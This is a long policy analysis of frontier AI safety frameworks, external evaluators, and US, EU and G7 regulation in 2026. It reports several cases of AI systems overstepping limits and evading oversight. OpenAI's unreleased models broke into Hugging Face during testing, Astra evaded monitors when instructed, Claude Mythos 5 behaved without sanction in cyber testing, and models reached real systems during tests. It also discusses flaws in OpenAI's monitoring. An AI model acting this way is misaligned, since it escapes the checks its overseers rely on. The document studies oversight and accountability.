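The document is much less specific about what happens when a model reaches a tier. OpenAI's Tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that can do an expert's work on complex, sustained tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra, which could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to, seems at least close to Tier 2. But the public text does not specify which safeguards Tier 2 would require, so it contains no specific commitment for OpenAI to break. The EU code requires a description of the safeguards for each tier and a forecast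 of when the company will reach the next one. OpenAI may have given both to the AI Office, but neither is in the public summary.

A complaint like the Midas Project's would therefore be harder to make under the new Frontier Governance Framework. In February, critics could point to a clause that named a category of model and a kind of safeguard, but the new framework has no equivalent. This change is consistent with legal risk encouraging vaguer promises, though it does not prove that this was OpenAI's reason. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the new framework, and lawyers tend to prefer flexible wording anyway.

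OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. When companies release new models every few weeks, this exception could apply at almost every deadline, and people may keep using the older model long after its replacement arrives.

OpenAI's legal framework and SB 53 differ most on internal use. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released, and "in some cases" to internal models, for risks that result from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 more broadly requires companies to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. For example, the law would cover the risk of an employee using an unreleased model to help make a weapon, but OpenAI's description of its framework's scope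 might not, because the model would not have circumvented oversight.

This gap became more important in July, when OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again asking whether OpenAI had followed its rules on misaligned models, and whether it had already passed its own red lines. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its Frontier Governance Framework. Unless OpenAI adds its new safety reviews for internal deployment to that framework, it could stop doing them without breaching the framework.

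## Who outside the company checks that a framework is followed?

Outsiders can check three things about a company with a safety framework: what its models can do, whether its evidence supports its claims about risk, and whether it followed its own procedure. Testers need only access to a model to measure its capabilities. Judging the claims about risk usually also requires confidential evidence, and checking procedure requires dated records and frank conversations with staff. Outsiders have the most experience measuring capabilities and the least experience checking procedure.

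### Testing models before release

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. The teams used their own methods, so they might catch something OpenAI's tests would miss.

Testers also need the right version of the model, because a company can keep training it after they finish testing. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model received early versions and the final candidates for launch. The testers included the US and UK government institutes and private organisations.

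The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body with no legal power to stop a release, but it can publish its findings. It reported an incident of unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during cyber testing, and Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it would study the incident too.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the final order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported.

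The White House finished the testing framework by the beginning of August. In September it had still not published the framework or indicated when it would, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies take part voluntarily, and neither they nor the government has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". Outsiders do not know which tests the government ran or what results would have worried officials. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level, so the government had less than 30 days to review it unless it received the model before the announcement.

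It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since a company that knew them could train its model to pass. But the government could still publish its standards and a list of the models it has reviewed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

Even a thorough test in the last month before release comes too late if the model has already caused harm. METR warned of this in January 2025, and the Hugging Face breach was a later example.

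### Reviewing the company's argument

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reviews, Anthropic argues that the risk is low and METR looks for gaps in the argument. This takes METR less work than building its own case, but it also makes METR more likely to miss a danger that Anthropic overlooked.

METR's access and its right to publish varied considerably, as four of the reviews show.

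| Published | Subject | METR's conclusion | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed with Anthropic's assessment | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February Risk Report | The report did not adequately support its conclusion | Some non-public material |
| 20 October 2026 | Misaligned AI, in the August Risk Report | Risk low, but questions about the method | The internal report only; Anthropic could veto publication |
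| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August Risk Report | Risk low, but the threshold plausibly crossed | The private report and extensive internal data; Anthropic could redact |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". METR had both the public report and a fuller version, so it could judge how much the public one left out.

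METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk itself could still have been very low. METR (2026) then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. METR kept the original review available and explained how the new one differed.

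The October review was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Without access to the underlying data, METR could check the report's reasoning but not its facts. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

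METR could check many more of the facts in November. It found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than her colleagues' official conclusion. After reading their assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, thezvi reported.

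METR also negotiated better terms for the November work than for the October review. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended on the missing evidence. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still could not check much of the reasoning, but they could tell where evidence was missing.

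### What the White House Accord promises

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders more access by accepting evaluators who would work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

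The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody can take a company to court simply for failing to appoint an auditor. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). California might still be able to act under SB 53 if a company lied about its audits.

Companies can also interpret the Accord in different ways. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An auditor normally checks whether a company follows its rules, while an evaluator may only test its models. Under that wording, a company could keep its pledge without letting anyone check whether it follows its safety framework.

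### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has discussed similar work with others, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see this information and report their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be experts in testing frontier models and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally.

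METR runs on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. If it lost a company's goodwill, it could therefore manage financially, but it would lose the access it needs for its work.

A company can find problems while preparing for an outside review. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models reached real computer systems during cyber tests, and disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its search had missed. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

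Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic found the mistake itself, because METR was going to look at the records.

Some security specialists doubt that METR's team is large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee sees. His criticism is fair if readers take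 METR's work as an audit of the whole company, but six people can investigate a few important questions well.

### OpenAI's first assessments

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the company's internal monitoring. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them and required them to use company devices on site, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

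Two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They also had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, each with a separate task. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the main terms.

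| Assessor | What it will examine | Time or access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Findings and lessons, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
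| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, and records of its behaviour and monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's team alone will have about 100 person-weeks, compared with six for the summer pilot. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, but it had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on a wider assessment of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

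Apollo has the most detailed published terms. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently.

Suppose an employee says that a team skipped a safety check, and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo could report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the claim without other evidence. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. But the records that would prove the claim may also belong to OpenAI, so readers might learn only that there was a dispute. The published terms do not mention an outside arbiter to settle such disputes.

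Public accounts of OpenAI's programme also do not describe a conflict-of-interest rule like Anthropic's. Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer, which makes it closer to a supplier than an auditor.

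### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Critics say OpenAI has given its assessors much less than Altman promised. The assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. If other employees contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

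OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the firings could make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

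OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask OpenAI for statements about things they learned informally.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi thought it plausible that the programme satisfies the Accord but falls short of Altman's earlier pledge. That seems right, because four assessments on agreed topics can count as "independent assessments" without giving anyone the access an employee has.

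### Who checks the procedure?

OpenAI's four assessors examine models, training and safeguards. As thezvi pointed out, none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR's work at Anthropic may come closer to such a check if its access is as broad as Anthropic describes, since Anthropic wants outsiders to assess its safety practices as well as its models.

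Checking whether a company followed its procedures would involve different evidence. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the Midas Project had only public documents. An auditor could have read the Safety Advisory Group's papers and found out whether OpenAI had decided before the release that the extra safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions, which may offer the first real view of part of that procedure. Governments may also force companies to reveal more. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California sued OpenAI in November. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. OpenAI has not been found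 liable, but a lawsuit can compel a company to hand over documents it would not show an assessor it had invited.

### Are invited checks worth having?

A company that chooses its assessors can pick friendly ones, limit assessors to convenient questions or decline to invite critical ones back. Anthropic's dealings with METR are evidence that this need not happen. METR criticised the February Risk Report in May, and Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later. But Anthropic could have responded differently, and a less established assessor might worry more about not being invited back.

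The companies' best argument for choosing their own assessors is that few organisations have the necessary expertise. Between June and November 2026, METR tested new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, examined OpenAI's monitoring, and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report. A regulator might well choose METR too, but the regulator could set the questions and guarantee access regardless of what METR had written in earlier assessments.

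Security justifies some redactions. AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Requiring evaluators to work on company devices and removing technical details from their reports both reduce these risks.

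OpenAI has a weaker case for keeping safety discussions from assessors who already work on its premises and devices. Some Slack channels may contain product plans and personal matters, but OpenAI could exclude those and let assessors read the ones about safety. Security also doesn't justify hiding the fact that something was redacted, which the terms of the summer pilot allowed. Apollo's right to explain what is missing is a clear improvement on those terms.

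None of these assessors can block a release, so for now they depend on publicity to influence a company. Companies worry that giving them this power would slow releases down. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and if every new model had to wait that long, a company could release at most four or five a year. But assessors could examine monitoring systems and approval procedures between releases, leaving only the new model's results to check at the end. Amodei has argued that the government should be able to block releases.

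## How could company thresholds and government rules be made to agree?

From January 2027, a developer that sells the same model in California, New York and Europe may have to report the same incident on three different schedules. California's law and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also use different death tolls to define severe harm, and the G7 code doesn't specify one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework to comply with the law. This leaves many of their most specific commitments in documents that no regulator enforces. Possible solutions range from combining the documents to having governments set the thresholds themselves.

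### One framework for several sets of rules

A company could write a single framework that meets every set of rules. METR's 2025 example framework is a useful starting point because METR based it on the EU code, which is more demanding about thresholds than California's law or the G7 code.

But a combined document can also cover several sets of rules by being vague about all of them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, promises only "appropriate" safeguards. A company could avoid this by adopting the strictest rule on each point.

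Suppose a company's framework contains this clause, which resembles OpenAI's High level: "A model reaches our biology threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. We will not release such a model until our safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk." The table shows what the company could add to make the clause also serve as evidence under the three main texts.

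| Text | What the clause lacks | Wording the company could add |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code | Outside tests, public results, security and monitoring | "Independent experts will test our models against this threshold. We will publish the results, protect the model's weights, and look for misuse after release." |
| EU code | A measurable tier, a safety margin and a forecast | "A model reaches this tier if it at least doubles novices' success rate on a fixed set of laboratory tasks, compared with internet access alone. We will assume that a model has reached the tier unless our tests rule it out. We expect our first such model between March and September 2027." |
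| SB 53 | California's scale of harm, internal use and a process for changes | "This threshold covers attacks that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including attacks planned with a model that only our staff can use. We will review it every year and publish any material change, with our reasons, within 30 days." |

The company would also have to justify to the EU's AI Office its choice of a doubling, describe the safeguards for this tier, and define a higher tier if one of its models had already reached this one.

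The EU wording is the hardest to apply. The laboratory trial of 153 novices could not quite rule out a doubling, so a company using that wording would have had to treat those mid-2025 models as over the threshold. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many participants, or roughly 600 people. A company would probably have to use quicker tests for most models and run a large trial only occasionally.

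The additions don't contradict one another, though publishing the full list of laboratory tasks might show attackers which steps matter most. The company could give regulators the full list and publish only a summary, as the EU code allows.

But regulators could still reach different verdicts on the same document. The AI Office would consider whether the company had kept the risk acceptably low, while California's Attorney General would consider whether it had kept its promises. Under the G7 scheme, the OECD would not check the answers.

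### What international standards could add

A shared standard could give companies and regulators the same terms and steps. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The main standards are ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI.

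Company safety frameworks and government codes are similar in outline. Both make particular people responsible for risk, involve senior management, call for outside input and provide for revisions. They differ more on how an organisation should get from a test result to a decision.

| Step | What frameworks could take from standards | What standards could take from frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Reasons for each threshold, and a link to the likelihood and severity of harm | Specific AI capabilities that trigger action |
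| Finding risks | A procedure for discovering new dangers, including a statement of what the company does not know | Scenarios of how people could misuse an advanced model |
| Analysing risks | Several methods, with an explanation of how to combine their results | Early indicators that trigger deeper tests |
| Deciding | A record of the evidence and of who approved the decision | Outside tests of models and safeguards |
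| Reducing risks | A plan for putting safeguards in place and checking what risk remains | Measures such as misuse filters and gradual release |

Agreement is harder because AI companies and risk managers use even basic terms differently. AI companies use "evaluation" for a test of a model, but in risk management it means comparing the results of an analysis with a limit. A company could therefore test a model dozens of times without ever comparing the results with a limit.

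Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear whether a company's levels represent the same amount of risk in different areas. For example, a hypothetical "high" biology rating might mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, or 100 expected deaths, while a "high" cyber rating might mean a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths, or 10 expected deaths. Both risks would be rated "high" even though one was ten times the other. Aviation instead uses a common limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

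ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices, contains a rule that AI companies could adopt sooner. A manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences between the two could create hazards. An AI standard could specify how thorough that examination must be for comparisons like Anthropic's between Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

Existing standards fit general-purpose models less well because they usually start from a product's intended use, and a model like Claude has thousands of uses. These standards may suit internal deployment better, since a company knows what its own staff use a model for.

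Standards also change slowly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic can revise its policy several times in one year. A standard that specified how to justify a threshold would probably last longer than one that set the threshold itself.

### A stronger G7 process

Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue in CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* that the G7's code can also connect national rules in two ways. It can serve as common guidance that influences private contracts and perhaps court decisions about liability, even though it is not binding. Governments can also build it into their laws by referring to it, using similar content or formally adopting it.

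The G7 is a plausible place to start. Most global companies developing advanced AI are based in its member countries, and 49 countries and regions had joined a group supporting its AI process by May 2024. G7 members' existing rules already overlap considerably with the code, so few of them would have to change course to adopt its terms. Companies would also avoid paying to prove the same thing several times.

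But a law that copied the current code would not contain a threshold, because the code has none. The G7 could start by adding some questions to its reporting scheme:

- Which capabilities would stop a release?
- How does the company test for them?
- Has any model reached one, and on what date?
- What did the company do next?

Every company would answer in the same format, and national regulators could check the answers under their own laws. The G7 would not first have to agree on how much danger is acceptable. The answers would show how companies differ, but each company could still choose a weak threshold.

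### Two company proposals on one day

Governments could set the thresholds themselves instead of letting companies choose them. They already set thresholds for training compute, but only to decide which developers the rules cover. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed linking further progress to safety.

Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use, and release. A model that crossed a specified capability threshold could not go ahead without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

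A law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would remove the biggest weakness of the company frameworks, which is that a developer can change its own rules. It would also go further than the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, because careless competitors would have to stop too. But legislators would still have to write the thresholds, and companies have struggled to do that for three years.

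thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but worries that a company determined to do so could easily game them, and cites Anthropic's separate compliance document as a warning. Progressive lawmakers want a more absolute limit. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would avoid debates about which safeguards are adequate, but regulators would still need a test for when a model counts as superintelligent.

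In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their two principles. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and human capabilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI argued that without shared standards, more cautious companies would be at a disadvantage.

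OpenAI proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if choosing among 10 equally likely pieces.

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it also reflects better algorithms. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, but one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the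 second has a perplexity of 4, because 16¹⁰⁰ equals 4²⁰⁰. The second seems much better, though both predict the passage equally well.

Developers could solve that problem by agreeing on a text and scoring each character instead of each piece. A harder problem, which Pachocki also acknowledged, is that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at planning an attack while its perplexity stayed the same. Perplexity might therefore help regulators decide when to look closely at a model, but they would still need separate tests for biology and hacking.

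OpenAI wants the first threshold to concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. This fits its finding that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a threshold also gives companies something more specific to demonstrate than general safety. But InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play. Amodei's proposal is much closer to a law in how it handles enforcement.

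### Federal bills and the states

Congress could pre-empt differing state rules, which means overriding them with one national law. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law must do this because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden certain state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of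 the state laws on frontier AI.

In October, Politico obtained a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It would require safety frameworks and independent evaluations but override state rules in the same three areas, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge.

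Anthropic's draft uses almost the same numbers as California's SB 53, but it uses them to determine when the government may step in, rather than which risks a company has to manage. The draft also requires the risk to be "imminent", which makes it much harder for the government to act. Suppose a model could help a novice make a weapon, but nobody knows of anyone who plans to do so. A company would have to manage that risk under SB 53, but under the draft a judge might find that it was not yet imminent.

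Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. In his comparison, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the draft has better provisions for auditors but a much weaker emergency shutdown power, and it gives regulators almost no power to write detailed rules. If regulators can't write those rules, Congress might have to pass a new law whenever a threshold becomes outdated.

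In defence of the weaker powers, Bullock also said that a president could use stronger ones against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since Washington had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A judge could protect a company from political retaliation, but Anthropic could have kept the judge's role and still let the government act on serious risks that were not yet imminent.

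After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). By 30 November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also thought that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause. Trahan had moved in a similar direction on 19 November, proposing to keep state laws that are more protective than the federal bill.

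A floor would give companies less uniformity than one national rule, because they would still have to follow the strictest state. Judges might also have to decide what "more protective" means. Annual audits like those in Illinois clearly add protection, but it is less clear whether a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, like New York's, does. It gives the state an earlier warning, but the reports may be less accurate.

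At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who represents the technology industry, argued that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He gave the example of states that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. Safety frameworks create few such conflicts. California requires them only from large companies, which can generally satisfy several states by following the strictest rule.

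Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). This makes a law that leaves stronger state rules in place more likely, though the White House may resist it. The Senate may also start from a different text, since Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International).

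### Could an agreement include China?

An agreement among G7 countries would leave out important Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' 2026 proposal for frontier safety policies in China is therefore a useful test of how far company thresholds can spread.

Both companies have already signed China's domestic safety commitments, which offer a starting point. A Chinese company could also adopt a threshold without joining a Western code. The same pathogen would threaten people in Shanghai and London, so the Chinese and British governments both have a reason to care whether a model can help a novice make one. Agreeing on the G7 code's passages about democratic values would be much harder.

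The main difficulty would be verification. If two companies published the same biology threshold but only one let outsiders test its models, the other's promise would be much less credible. The US and Chinese governments could start by agreeing on what counts as an incident, which might be easier than agreeing on when a company must stop. They would need a shared definition to make good use of the reporting hotline that, Amodei notes, the White House has taken steps to set up with China.

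Other countries could still adopt stricter rules without an agreement with China. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If Amodei is right, US developers could accept a short delay at a threshold without losing their lead.

### The case against agreeing too early

The thresholds that companies could agree on today may be too weak. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attack from a biology test, and Anthropic redefined two of its thresholds in 2026. If governments had written the earlier versions into law, they might now be enforcing definitions that the company had found unworkable. But they might also have prevented Anthropic from raising its threshold for novel weapons without a good explanation.

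Early agreement can also use up political attention. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, warned that the draft could forestall stronger regulation just when lawmakers were unusually willing to act. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected on similar grounds to a three-year ban on states adding rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". States can try different rules while Congress watches what works. If California and New York had had to wait for Congress, neither would have a law on safety frameworks today.

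Waiting has drawbacks too. Companies have been weakening their voluntary promises while governments debate, and every year without common terms makes their frameworks harder to compare. The danger of agreeing early depends on what the agreement covers. An imperfect deadline for reporting incidents, or an imperfect common format for test results, would do little damage, but a fixed limit on acceptable danger could do much more, especially if it prevented states from setting a stricter one.

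Governments could therefore standardise the evidence first and treat any early threshold as a minimum with an expiry date. If Congress passed a biology threshold that expired after two years, for example, supporters of a weak threshold would have to defend it again with newer evidence, and states could set stricter ones in the meantime.
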